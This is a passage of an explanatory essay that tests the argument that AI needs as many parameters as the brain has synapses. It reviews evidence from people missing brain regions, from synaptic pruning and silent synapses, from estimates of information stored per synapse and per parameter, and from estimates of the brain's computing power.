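Scans of this kind track blood oxygen, so some of the signal may come from blood vessels, which the two hemispheres share. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, traced one unexpected correlation in a child's brain to that cause. But they also found organised activity in the disconnected hemispheres, despite low blood flow. Activity is therefore a poor guide to which connections the brain needs for thinking, which is what the counting argument is about.

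### Life with one hemisphere

Some people think nearly normally after losing half of their synapses, which suggests that ordinary thinking doesn't need all of them. *Reorganization of the Social Brain* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2021) describes four such adults. Surgeons had removed or disconnected the right hemisphere in three and the left in the fourth, at ages from 3 months to 20 years. All four had finished high school. The three with right-sided surgery had an average IQ of 93.7, and the woman with left-sided surgery scored within one standard deviation of their average. Four healthy adults averaged 98.8. The patients made small talk and laughed at jokes with the researchers, but they described some social difficulties in daily life, such as having few friends or misreading non-verbal signals.

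The study shows that a person with one hemisphere can have an IQ score in the normal range. The five-point gap between the patients and the healthy adults does not measure how much losing a hemisphere lowers IQ, because Kliemann and colleagues chose healthy adults who matched the patients in basic cognitive ability, and the two groups took different IQ tests.

It is not typical. Bauer and colleagues invited everyone who had had a hemispherotomy at their hospital in Bonn between 1992 and 2015, and list full-scale IQs for 22 of the 26 people they analysed. The scores ranged from 47 to 102 and averaged 73. Eight people scored below 70 and only two above 90. On the usual scale, about 96 percent of the population scores higher than 73.

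The way participants were selected explains much of the difference between the two studies. Kliemann and colleagues excluded people with autism, psychosis, premature birth, other major illnesses or current psychiatric medication. The same rules applied to patients, except that they could have epilepsy and brain surgery. Brain scanning also excludes people who can't lie still. Blauwblomme and colleagues enrolled eight of the ten children who had a hemispherotomy at their hospital over two years, then dropped six because of movement, continuing seizures in the disconnected hemisphere or behavioural problems. One of the two who remained was a boy who attended an ordinary high school and knew three languages. His case alone would make the results of the operation look much better than they usually are.

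The Bonn average has the opposite fault, because it reflects the effects of the disease as well as the loss of a hemisphere. Most of these patients had seizures for years before surgery, often from infancy, and the illness or the drugs may have harmed the remaining hemisphere. Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues (2004) followed a larger group in *The cognitive outcome of hemispherectomy in 71 children* and found that scores usually changed little between the operation and follow-up, so most of the deficit was there before surgery. Children whose cortex had formed abnormally did worst, and such malformations can affect both hemispheres.

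The individual results from Bonn fit this explanation. The person with an IQ of 102 had 659 cubic centimetres of damaged tissue, one of the largest lesions in the group, while someone with an IQ of 56 had 256. Across all 22 people, lesion volume and IQ were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.04). Since the operation disconnects the whole hemisphere anyway, extra damage on that side has little effect, and the scores probably depend more on the health of the other side.

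One able person without a right hemisphere is enough to show that the abilities this person has don't strictly require both hemispheres. This holds even though the average IQ in a group with severe epilepsy was 73.

But some abilities do suffer. The three people with right-sided surgery in Kliemann's study averaged 100 on verbal tests and only 84 on perceptual ones. In Bonn, the 21 people with both verbal and performance scores averaged 79 on the verbal tests and 70 on the performance tests, which cover perception and speed. Even those who had lost the use of the left hemisphere, which handles language in most people, did better on the verbal tests (78 against 71). Neuropsychologists call this crowding. When one hemisphere has to do everything, language tends to be preserved at the expense of spatial skills. If that explanation is right, a single hemisphere is short of capacity, and the missing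 one would have been useful. Part of the gap may instead arise because many performance tests are timed and the operation leaves one hand weak.

All these people fell ill or had surgery by early middle age, most of them as children, when the brain reorganises easily. Losing brain tissue as an adult is a harder test. In *Case Report*, Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022) describe a man who lost nearly all of his right hemisphere to a stroke at 39. Three years later he returned to part-time work as a graphic designer. Six years after the stroke he spoke fluently and scored 26 out of 30 on a general cognitive test, losing three of the four points on visual and spatial tasks. He recognised 8 of 20 incomplete pictures, compared with a normal average of 13. He walked with a stiff, weak left side and could not see the left half of his visual field. Fisher and colleagues recruited him as a high-functioning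 patient, and outcomes after such strokes vary widely. His case extends the evidence to adults, but only for the right hemisphere and mainly for verbal reasoning.

### People born without a cerebellum or a temporal lobe

The cerebellum has most of the brain's neurons, so a person without one is missing more neurons than a person without a hemisphere. *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) describes a woman of 24 who had never had a cerebellum. She went to hospital with dizziness and nausea. She had learned to walk and speak years later than other children, and her gait was still unsteady and her speech slightly slurred. But she could understand others and live an ordinary life.

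So most of the brain's neurons are not necessary for language and everyday reasoning. We can't conclude much about synapses from this, because the cerebellum's granule cells receive so few of them. Her case is a strong reason not to set the size of an AI by the whole brain's 86 billion neurons, but it hardly affects estimates that start from the synapses of the neocortex.

*Frontal language areas do not emerge in the absence of temporal language areas* (Tuckute, Paunov and colleagues, 2022) describes a woman who lacked part of her neocortex. She grew up without a left temporal lobe, probably because of a stroke before or soon after birth. The left temporal lobe is central to understanding speech in most people, and an adult who loses it usually has severe trouble with language. Her language was normal, and her right hemisphere processed it. Her left frontal lobe was intact and responded to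 other demanding tasks, but not to language. The wiring of the cortex evidently depends on which other regions are present. If the loss comes early enough, a person can manage without a region that most people need for language.

### Hydrocephalus

The most extreme claims about missing brain tissue are about people with hydrocephalus, a condition in which fluid builds up in the brain's inner chambers and presses the tissue against the skull. The British paediatrician John Lorber became known for these claims in 1980, when *Science* ran a news article titled "Is Your Brain Really Necessary?". He described a student with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics whose scan showed a layer of brain about a millimetre thick, instead of the normal several centimetres.

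If that was accurate, the student's cortex was tiny. If the inside of the skull is treated as a sphere of 1,400 cubic centimetres, a lining one millimetre thick has a volume of only about 60 cubic centimetres. A lining one centimetre thick would still look alarmingly thin on a scan, but its volume would be about 520 cubic centimetres, roughly that of the grey matter in a man's neocortex. The case therefore depends on a difference of a few millimetres, which the scanners of the 1970s could not measure reliably. Lorber also never published the detailed measurements others would need to check the claim.

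Feuillet, Dufour and Pelletier (2007) used a much better scanner for *Brain of a white-collar worker*, a short report on a 44-year-old French man whose skull was mostly full of fluid. Doctors had treated him for hydrocephalus when he was a baby, and he came to hospital decades later because of a weak leg. His IQ was 75, which is well below average, but he worked as a civil servant and was married with two children. The report's images are striking, but it doesn't give a measured volume for the remaining brain tissue.

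A thin layer of brain may also contain more neurons than it seems to. When fluid builds up slowly, the pressure stretches and flattens the tissue, and much of what is lost is white matter. Neurons and synapses in the grey matter can survive this flattening. To show that hydrocephalus patients think with a tenth of the usual connections, someone would have to count their cells and synapses after death, and neither of these famous cases includes a count. The cases show that a brain can work after great distortion, but they are weak evidence about how many synapses it needs.

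### Synapses that disappear with age

Healthy people lose synapses too. Children have more of them per cubic millimetre of cortex than adults do, which suggests that the brain can lose many and still improve at thinking.

The classic evidence is an electron-microscope study of 21 brains from people who died between birth and the age of 90. According to the summary in *Dendritic Spine Initiation in Brain Development, Learning and Diseases* (Khanal and Hotulainen, 2021), the density of synapses in one layer of the frontal cortex peaked between the ages of one and two, at about 50 percent above the adult average. It then fell by about a third by age 16 and stayed level until old age.

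Counts of dendritic spines suggest a steeper fall. Spines are the small bumps on dendrites where most excitatory synapses sit, and a light microscope can show them if the neuron takes up a dye. In *The Protracted Maturation of Associative Layer IIIC Pyramidal Neurons* (2019), Petanjek, Sedmak and colleagues review their group's counts in the human prefrontal cortex, the part behind the forehead. The original study covered about thirty people, from newborns to the elderly. Spines were two to three times as dense in childhood as in adulthood, and the loss continued into people's twenties.

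These data have limits. Each brain was measured at only one age, so the decline comes from comparing different people, with only a handful at any age. The stain colours a small share of neurons and favours large ones, and the team counted spines on two kinds of large neuron in a single area. Petanjek and colleagues note that the surplus is largest in the prefrontal cortex and smallest in the areas that first receive signals from the senses, so these data don't justify halving the count of connections for the whole neocortex. The fall in spine density after age two and a half is a real loss of spines, not the same number spread along longer dendrites, because by that age the dendrites of these neurons look much like an adult's.

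Some researchers doubt that the loss of synapses in adolescence is large. *Rethinking schizophrenia in the context of normal neurodevelopment* (Catts, Fung and colleagues, 2013) reviews measurements of the proteins that make up synapses. In the human prefrontal cortex, the amounts of these proteins rise through childhood and then stay fairly steady into adulthood, with no sign of a sharp drop in the teens. Many synapses could still be lost without such a drop if the surviving ones grow.

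A study of monkeys gives some support for that. Wildenberg, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice*, used electron microscopes to compare the visual cortex of macaques and mice at several ages. The macaques lost many synapses. In the upper layers, the density of synapses on dendrites fell by 65 percent between the ages of 75 days and about eight years. Inhibitory neurons also made fewer contacts on cell bodies, and the remaining contacts grew by about two thirds.

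In mice, by contrast, the density of excitatory synapses rose by 60 percent between 14 and 105 days after birth, when a mouse grows from a pup into an adult. Only later did it fall, with the drop visible by the age of about a year and a half. Khanal and Hotulainen cite an earlier mouse study that found a decline over nearly the same early period. Wildenberg and colleagues suggest that researchers using older methods counted filopodia as synapses. Young dendrites have many of these thin protrusions, which are easy to mistake for spines unless the microscope also shows whether an axon makes contact. This error would inflate the numbers in young animals and make the density appear to decline with age.

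The same error could affect the human spine counts, which also come from light microscopes. This may be one reason they show a larger fall than the electron-microscope study of 21 brains, though that study also looked at different cells. However, Wildenberg and colleagues examined only one animal for each age and dataset, so an unusual mouse could distort the trend. Their macaque results agree with the human data, and macaques are much more closely related to us than mice are.

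Adults have fewer synapses per cubic millimetre than toddlers because of pruning, yet they reason better, so more connections do not automatically mean more ability. But toddlers may need the extra synapses for learning, with experience selecting the useful ones. Counts of 1.5 × 10^14 synapses come from adults, after pruning. If the whole neocortex once had 50 percent more, and needed them to learn, then the brain required about 2.2 × 10^14. Similarly, engineers can often remove many weights from an artificial network after training, but this doesn't prove that they could have trained the smaller network from the start.

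### Synapses that cannot transmit on their own

Some synapses that remain in an adult may have no effect most of the time. At an excitatory synapse, the transmitter glutamate acts on two main kinds of receptor. AMPA receptors respond at once and excite the receiving cell. NMDA receptors stay blocked unless something else has already raised the cell's voltage. A synapse with only NMDA receptors is called "silent" because a spike has no effect when the receiving cell is at rest.

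Vardalaki, Chung and Harnett (2022) imaged individual proteins at 2,234 synapses in the visual cortex of adult mice and found that about a quarter had no AMPA receptors. Neuroscientists had long believed that these silent synapses were common in young brains but nearly absent in adults. *Filopodia are a structural substrate for silent synapses in adult neocortex* reports that they sat at the tips of filopodia, which made up about 30 percent of all the protrusions on the dendrites. In a further experiment, the team made the neuron fire just after glutamate reached a filopodium. *Learning with filopodia and spines* (Albesa-González and Clopath, 2024) reports that this strengthened the filopodia but not the mature spines, and that some filopodia began to look like spines within minutes.

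Wildenberg and colleagues counted only 0.005 filopodia per thousandth of a millimetre of dendrite in an adult mouse, compared with 0.69 spine synapses. By those figures, filopodia make up less than 1 percent of the protrusions, about one-fortieth of the share Vardalaki's team found in the same part of the brain.

Most of the conflict probably comes from different definitions of a filopodium. Wildenberg and colleagues used the word only for a long protrusion that forms no synapse. Vardalaki's team used it for thin protrusions without a distinct head, and the ones they found had synapses at the tip. Wildenberg and colleagues would have recorded these as spine synapses. They also couldn't determine how many of their spine synapses were silent, because ordinary electron microscopy shows the shape of a synapse but not which receptors it has. The samples differed too, since Vardalaki's team examined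 cells in layer 5, while the filopodia count covers layer 4 and includes many thick dendrites close to the cell body.

A third estimate falls between the two, much closer to Vardalaki's. According to Khanal and Hotulainen, about 20 percent of the spines in adult mouse cortex lack PSD-95, a protein that anchors receptors in mature synapses. This group combines filopodia that have no synapse with thin spines that have unstable ones, so it is not a count of silent synapses either. A range of 20 to 30 percent seems reasonable for immature protrusions in mice, but it may not hold for people.

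These synapses may also be less silent than their name suggests. Zhuo (2023), in *Silent synapses in pain-related anterior cingulate cortex*, points out that researchers usually identify them while holding the cell body at its resting voltage. The voltage may be higher far out on a dendrite, where a synapse with only NMDA receptors might work well. Many "silent" synapses could therefore contribute whenever their neighbours are active.

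Silent synapses may matter even when they transmit nothing. Albesa-González and Clopath built a computer model of one neuron in which filopodia compete strongly to become spines, while established spines change only gradually. The neuron could pick out new patterns in its inputs without quickly losing the old ones. A model cannot show that mouse brains work this way, but it suggests a plausible use for a reserve of silent synapses. Without that reserve, an adult might still remember everything but learn new things more slowly.

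### How many neurons fire at once

Far fewer synapses are active at any moment than are able to transmit. The main limit is energy. Each spike lets charged atoms leak across the cell's membrane, and the cell must spend energy pumping them back. The brain's energy supply is nearly constant, so it sets a ceiling on the average firing rate:

highest average rate = (energy supply − energy needed at rest) / (number of neurons × energy per spike)

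Attwell and Laughlin (2001) estimated in *An Energy Budget for Signaling in the Grey Matter of the Brain* that spikes and their effects on receiving cells use most of the energy in rodent grey matter. They predicted that an energy-efficient brain would have no more than 15 percent of its neurons active together. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, did a similar calculation for the human cortex, where each spike uses more energy because the neurons are larger. He estimated an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. If active neurons fire 16 times a second and the others are silent, that average allows only 1 percent of neurons to be active at once.

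Both results depend on how much energy a spike is estimated to use. *Energy-Efficient Action Potentials in Hippocampal Mossy Fibers* (Alle, Roth and Geiger, 2009) used recordings to show that some axons waste far less energy than Attwell and Laughlin had assumed. If spikes use less energy, neurons could fire more often on the same supply. Electrode recordings don't help much in determining the average firing rate, because researchers locate neurons by their spikes and so miss the quietest ones. But no plausible correction would let most of the cortex fire at high rates at the same time.

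One of the comparisons between brains and chips uses an average rate of 0.7 spikes per second for each neuron. At that rate, about 0.7 percent of neurons fire in any hundredth of a second. If those neurons had an average number of connections, their spikes would reach about 10^12 of the neocortex's 1.5 × 10^14 synapses. Many of the synapses reached would fail to release any transmitter.

The brain needs more connections for thinking than the trillion that are active in any hundredth of a second. A different set of neurons fires in the next hundredth of a second, and another when the person changes the subject. Even at Lennie's low average, a neuron fires more than 500 times in an hour, although the rates are so uneven that some fire far less. A neuron's silence can also carry information, since the cells downstream respond to which of their inputs are firing and which are not. A trillion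 is fewer than the total parameters of the largest published AI models, but the fair comparison is with the number of active parameters.

### From 150 trillion to 50 trillion

How far could the evidence bring the number down? A deliberately generous calculation starts with 1.5 × 10^14 synapses in the neocortex, halves them because some people do well with one hemisphere, and takes off 30 percent of the rest as silent:

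1.5 × 10^14 × 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 5 × 10^13

That is about 19 times the number of parameters in Kimi K3, compared with 54 times for the full count. Deciding every doubtful point in favour of a smaller count reduces it by only a factor of three. People who think that AI can match human abilities with a trillion parameters need another argument, such as that AI is better designed or that a parameter does more than a synapse.

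The true figure could well be higher, because each step is open to dispute. The starting number could be off by a factor of about two in either direction, and it leaves out everything beneath the neocortex. The 30 percent subtracted for silent synapses comes from protrusions on excitatory neurons in mice, but the calculation applies it to every kind of synapse in people. The calculation also assumes that the anatomists who produced the human total counted silent synapses. If they missed some, it subtracts synapses that were never in the total. If silent synapses are a reserve for learning, an AI that learns as people do might need something equivalent.

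Combining the two reductions is even more speculative, because a hemisphere that has to do the work of two may have turned many of its silent synapses into working ones. Nobody has counted the synapses of a person who grew up with one hemisphere, so half the usual number is a guess. The remaining hemisphere might have kept connections it would otherwise have pruned. If its synapses were as dense as those in a toddler's cortex, 50 percent above the adult level, it would have about 1.1 × 10^14 of them, three quarters of the normal total for both hemispheres.

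The weakest step in the argument is to infer, from a child's recovery after losing a hemisphere, that the lost tissue would have gone unused. The recovery shows only that a growing brain has spare capacity. A child who loses the left hemisphere early usually learns to talk because the right hemisphere takes on work it would not otherwise have done. An adult who loses the left hemisphere usually loses most of her speech, so that hemisphere was plainly in use.

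## How many parameters a synapse or a neuron is worth

Even by a deliberately low count, the neocortex has about 19 times as many synapses as Kimi K3 has parameters. This makes the brain the larger network only if a synapse does about as much as a parameter, which is the second premise of the counting argument. Testing that premise requires an estimate of how many parameters a synapse is worth. Researchers have tried to estimate this from the information each can store, the size of the artificial network needed to imitate a neuron, and the amount of arithmetic needed to do the brain's work. Their estimates range from less than one parameter per synapse to several thousand.

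### How many strengths a synapse can have

Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A device with N distinguishable states can store log₂N bits, so a switch with two positions stores one bit and a dial with 32 positions stores five. The number of bits a synapse can store therefore depends on how many distinguishable strengths it can have. Strong synapses sit on large spines, so anatomists estimate a synapse's strength from the volume of the spine's head.

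The number of levels depends on how precisely the brain sets a synapse's size, as well as on the spread of sizes. If the brain can set size only roughly, two similar sizes mean the same thing. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured this precision with a natural experiment. An axon sometimes makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both receive the same spikes and sit on the same cell, so they should end up the same size if experience sets their strength. Any difference between them shows how imprecise the process is.

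The main sample came from a rat's hippocampus, a region that forms new memories, and measured 6 by 6 by 5 thousandths of a millimetre. It held 449 synapses, including ten suitable pairs, and two other rats supplied seven more pairs. The two spine heads in each pair were nearly identical in volume, with a typical standard deviation of 8.3 percent of the pair's average. Small spines matched as closely as large ones. Seventeen pairs drawn at random would match this well about once in 5,000 tries. When one axon contacted two different dendrites, the sizes of the two spine heads were unrelated.

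The largest spine heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues worked out how many levels fit into this range if neighbouring levels may overlap, as long as an ideal observer could still tell them apart 69 percent of the time:

number of levels = log 60 / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × z) ≈ 26

Here z ≈ 1.02 is the 69 percent threshold in standard deviations. Each level is about 17 percent larger than the one below, and 26 such steps multiply the volume by 60. A synapse could therefore store about log₂26 ≈ 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76 percent gives 23 levels and 4.5 bits.

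The brain can't read a synapse's strength this precisely from one spike, because many synapses release transmitter for only a fraction of the spikes that reach them. If a synapse responds to one spike in ten, reducing the random error to 8.3 percent requires averaging over about 1,300 spikes, which takes 22 minutes at one spike per second. A parameter, by contrast, has its full effect every time the model uses it.

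Members of the same group later revised the method in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024). They sorted 288 spine heads from the same tissue sample into bins as wide as the typical mismatch within a pair, which gave 24 bins. Each synapse could store 4.59 bits if spines filled all the bins equally, and it stores 4.1 bits with the actual frequencies. The new method is less sensitive to outliers. Adding one very large spine from an earlier study raises its count only from 24 to 25, while the old method's count would have risen from 26 to 39.

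The close agreement between the two results is partly luck. Using only the ten pairs from the main sample, Samavat and colleagues found a mismatch of 12 percent instead of 8.3, which allows fewer levels. But they also used the full range of spine sizes, a factor of 163 instead of 60, which allows more. The mismatch has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so ten pairs give only a rough estimate of it.

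*Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues, 2022) suggests a much lower figure for the neocortex. The researchers mapped 1,960 synapses between 334 neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse. In 160 cases, exactly two of the synapses joined the same two cells, often on different branches. The sizes fitted a model in which each synapse is in either a small or a large state, with graded variation around it. The two synapses were in the same state in about 82 percent of pairs, but their graded variations were unrelated. Dorkenwald and colleagues suspect that much of the graded variation is random, since spines keep changing size even when drugs block neural activity. In that case, the size of such a synapse would store at most one bit.

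They also allow that activity near one branch could set the graded part, so two distant synapses might each record something real that the other doesn't. Bartol's pairs were within a few thousandths of a millimetre of each other and would have shared such local influences. The two states appeared only at synapses between neurons of this one type. When Dorkenwald and colleagues included all excitatory synapses onto the same cells, the two peaks merged into one.

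Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, compiled published spine measurements from several mammals, including samples of human cortex. They estimated that a spine's volume or surface area holds 2 to 3 bits and its length 4 to 5. The length estimate is probably weak evidence about learning, because the length of the spine's neck was one of the few features that did not match in Bartol's pairs. Their method also measures only how much the spines vary relative to an assumed level of noise, not whether experience caused the variation.

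The evidence is therefore consistent with anything from 1 to nearly 5 bits for the strength of a synapse. Bartol's figure is the best known, but it comes from rat hippocampus, while the counting argument is mostly about human neocortex.

### How much a parameter can store

Developers usually store each parameter as a 16-bit number, but a model can't store 16 bits of useful information in each one. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much it can store. They generated biographies of imaginary people with random birth dates, universities and employers, trained models on them, and tested which facts the models could recall. Because they had drawn the facts at random, they knew how many bits each one contained. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared around 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100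 times. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits after training did not reduce how much they stored. A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts stored only moderately less per parameter than an ordinary model, although it used less than a tenth of its parameters at a time.

In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. As they added strings, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This is higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's figure, partly because Morris and colleagues counted every improvement in predicting a string, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li counted a fact about a person only if the model could produce it when asked.

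With Bartol's figure for synapses and Morris's for parameters, the comparison comes out as follows:

1.5 × 10^14 synapses × 4.7 bits ≈ 7 × 10^14 bits

10^12 parameters × 3.6 bits = 3.6 × 10^12 bits

ratio ≈ 200

So the neocortex could hold about 200 times as much information as a model with a trillion parameters, while having 150 times as many synapses as the model has parameters. At these rates, a synapse is worth 1.3 parameters. Other published figures make the result a few times higher or lower.

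| Bits per synapse | Basis | Ratio at 3.6 bits per parameter | Ratio at 2 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dorkenwald and colleagues, if only the two states store anything | 42 | 75 |
| 2.5 | Karbowski and Urban, middle of their range | 104 | 188 |
| 4.1 | Samavat and colleagues | 171 | 308 |
| 4.7 | Bartol and colleagues | 196 | 353 |

Both rates for parameters come from models far smaller than a trillion parameters, so the table assumes that they hold at larger sizes.

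The table also leaves out what brains store by changing their wiring. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, calculated how much computer storage a complete list of human synapses would need. Even in a compact format, recording only which two cells a synapse joins, and through which of their branch endings, takes 9 bytes (72 bits), about 15 times as much as recording its strength.

The list needs most of those bits to identify one neuron among tens of billions. A growing neuron has far fewer options because it can connect only to cells within reach. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* gives the upper limit as the logarithm of the number of places where a new synapse could grow. For example, a choice between 16 partners would store 4 bits, which would nearly double the capacity of a synapse rather than multiply it by 15.

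### Capacity is not content

Samavat's figure of 4.1 bits per synapse is an upper limit on how much information a synapse stores. If someone shuffled the sizes of all the synapses in a brain, its owner would know nothing, but the distribution of spine sizes would be unchanged and Samavat's method would still give 4.1 bits. The figures for language models measure what a working model could reproduce. The ratio of 200 therefore compares the brain's maximum capacity with a language model's performance, and a fair ratio could be a good deal lower.

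Models of memory suggest that a network can't make full use of finely graded synapses. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* calculates how much a network can retain when new memories keep overwriting old ones. If the network has few synapses, the number of strengths each one can take hardly affects how much information it stores. Extra strengths help when there are many synapses, but each synapse stores less as the network grows. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* shows, for a standard model of associative memory, that groups of synapses can hold information that doesn't appear in any of them separately. Adding up the bits in individual synapses can therefore overestimate or underestimate what the network stores.

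In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer used experiments on reading and on memory for pictures and words to estimate how fast people take in lasting information and how fast they lose it. He concluded that an adult retains about 10^9 bits. This is slightly more than a millionth of the brain's estimated capacity of 7 × 10^14 bits, and at 3.6 bits per parameter it would fit into a model with about 280 million parameters. His tests covered what people can recall or recognise, so they missed most of what it takes to see, walk or understand speech. Those skills may take up far more room than facts do. Still, his estimate is a reason to doubt that people need all of the brain's capacity for their knowledge of the world.

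Storing more isn't always an advantage, either, because a network with too much capacity for its data can simply memorise it. Morris and colleagues found that once the training text exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised less of each passage and relied more on general patterns.

### An artificial network that imitates one neuron

A neuron may do much more than an artificial unit. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured this using a detailed computer simulation of a large pyramidal neuron from rat cortex, with 1,278 synapses spread over its dendrites. They sent random spikes into the synapses, recorded when the simulated cell fired, and trained artificial networks of different depths to predict its spikes to within a thousandth of a second. The networks needed five to eight layers of units to match the cell well.

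NMDA receptors make the effect of one synapse depend on activity at its neighbours. When they were removed from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer could imitate it. The intact cell therefore needed a deeper network mostly because synapses on the same branch interact, whereas an artificial unit simply adds up its inputs.

The size of the copy gives another exchange rate. The networks had millions of parameters for 1,278 synapses, or thousands per synapse. If this rate were right, a brain-scale AI would need 10^17 parameters or more, and the higher figures in the counting argument would look reasonable.

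One good reason to reject it is that the number of parameters depends on the kind of network that copies the neuron. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler and colleagues (2023) matched the same simulated cell with fewer than 10,000 parameters, or fewer than eight per synapse. Their model has slowly fading internal memories and combines its inputs in two stages, as a neuron with dendrites does. Beniaguev's networks had to build both features out of simpler parts, so most of their millions of parameters reflected a poor fit between the networks' design and the neuron.

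Copying a device exactly also takes more computing than doing its job. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator, for example, takes vastly more computing than adding two numbers. Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), which summarizes his study of the brain's computing power, compares two estimates for the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina's job is to detect edges and motion, and arrived at 10^9 calculations per second. Scaling up recent networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times as much. Moravec's figure is too low, since the retina can also anticipate motion and adapt to changing light. But nobody knows how much of the difference is needed for the retina's job and how much is needed only to match individual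 cells.

For the same reason, nobody knows whether thinking depends on the exact millisecond of each spike, which Beniaguev's test required the copy to match. If the brain averages over many neurons, a cruder copy of each would do. The reply doesn't undermine the structural finding that a cortical neuron can combine its inputs in ways a single artificial unit can't, however many parameters a neuron is worth.

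*Dendritic Action Potentials and Computation in Human Layer 2/3 Cortical Neurons* (Gidon et al., 2020) reports recordings from dendrites in brain tissue that surgeons had removed from patients. Some dendrites produced electrical spikes that were strongest when the input just reached the threshold and weakened as the input grew. In a computer model, this response let a single neuron compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on.

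An ordinary artificial unit can't do this. If each input alone is strong enough to switch the unit on, both together push its sum even higher, and it stays on. The standard solution takes two hidden units and an output unit, with nine parameters in all. By that measure, one dendrite with two inputs would be worth nine parameters. But an engineer could get the same result from one unit, without adding parameters, by choosing a function f that rises and then falls. Gidon and colleagues also didn't show that neurons in a living brain use their dendrites this way.

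Dendrites also make it matter where a synapse sits. If each main dendrite combines its own inputs before the cell adds up the results, moving a synapse from one dendrite to another changes what the cell responds to. *Morpho-electric diversity of human hippocampal CA1 pyramidal neurons* uses a formula that counts the arrangements a cell could tell apart. For m dendrites with k synapses each and d separate input fibres, the capacity in bits is:

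B = 2 × log₂ C(C(k + d − 1, k) + m − 1, m)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The inner term counts the ways to fill one dendrite with inputs, and the outer term counts the ways to combine m such dendrites. For a cell with 10,000 synapses from 2,000 fibres, the formula gives about 15,600 bits if the cell adds up all its inputs together, and about 54,900 if it has ten independent dendrites. Dividing the same number of synapses among independent dendrites therefore makes the capacity three and a half times as large. Like the other counts of possible states, this is an upper limit on what the cell could learn.

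Chavlis and Poirazi (2025), in *Dendrites Endow Artificial Neural Networks with Accurate, Robust and Parameter-Efficient Learning*, tested whether artificial networks benefit from the same arrangement. Their networks first combine groups of inputs on artificial dendrites, each of which receives only part of the image. They classified pictures of digits, clothing and similar objects at least as well as ordinary networks, with far fewer parameters. The tasks were small by current standards, but if the result held for large models, it would weaken the counting argument, because designers could gain the advantage of dendrites without matching the brain's number of synapses.

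### How much arithmetic the brain's work takes

We can also estimate the exchange rate from the whole brain. Carlsmith interviewed more than 30 experts and tried four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any mental task a person can. He gives most weight to estimates built up from the brain's mechanisms. These assume that what happens inside a cell matters to thinking only if it changes the signals the cell sends to others, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

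The main calculation has three factors:

1. Carlsmith assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
2. Each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reach a synapse every second.
3. Each arrival takes 1 to 100 FLOP. One is enough to add the synapse's strength to a running total, and the rest allows for more complicated effects.

Multiplying them gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The figures used so far for the neocortex, 1.5 × 10^14 synapses and 0.7 spikes per second, give about 10^14 FLOP/s if each spike arriving at a synapse takes one FLOP, and about 10^16 if it takes a hundred.

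Carlsmith also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing when it fires. For 10^11 neurons, that again comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The upper end is enough to run a well-known set of equations for the electrical behaviour of a cell, which he expects many specialists to consider more detail than necessary. He thinks learning probably fits into the same range, partly because many of its processes are slow. He expects other signals, such as hormones and those from non-neuronal cells, to add little, because they are mostly slower or less precisely targeted than spikes.

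A second method estimates how much computation a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales that up to the whole brain. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories takes about 10^9 FLOP per picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the ten pictures a second that a person can recognise. The visual cortex has perhaps 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, so if the network did everything the visual cortex does, the whole brain would need only 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s. But the visual cortex does much more than name objects, and in 2020 such networks still made mistakes that people don't make, so the true figure must be higher by an unknown factor. The same method applied to the retina gives 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s, depending on the retina estimate used and whether it is scaled by mass, neurons or energy use. Carlsmith puts little weight on these results.

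Physics suggests an upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If a computer needs no more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases, then 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough. That condition is an assumption about software, and Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive. The last method compares communication between neurons with communication inside computers of known speed, and he mentions it mainly to encourage others to pursue it.

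Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that the task needs more than 10^21 at less than 10 percent. These are the personal judgements of a philosopher by training, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates. He compares estimating a sufficient amount to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows how many are enough for a crossing but not how few a better design could use.

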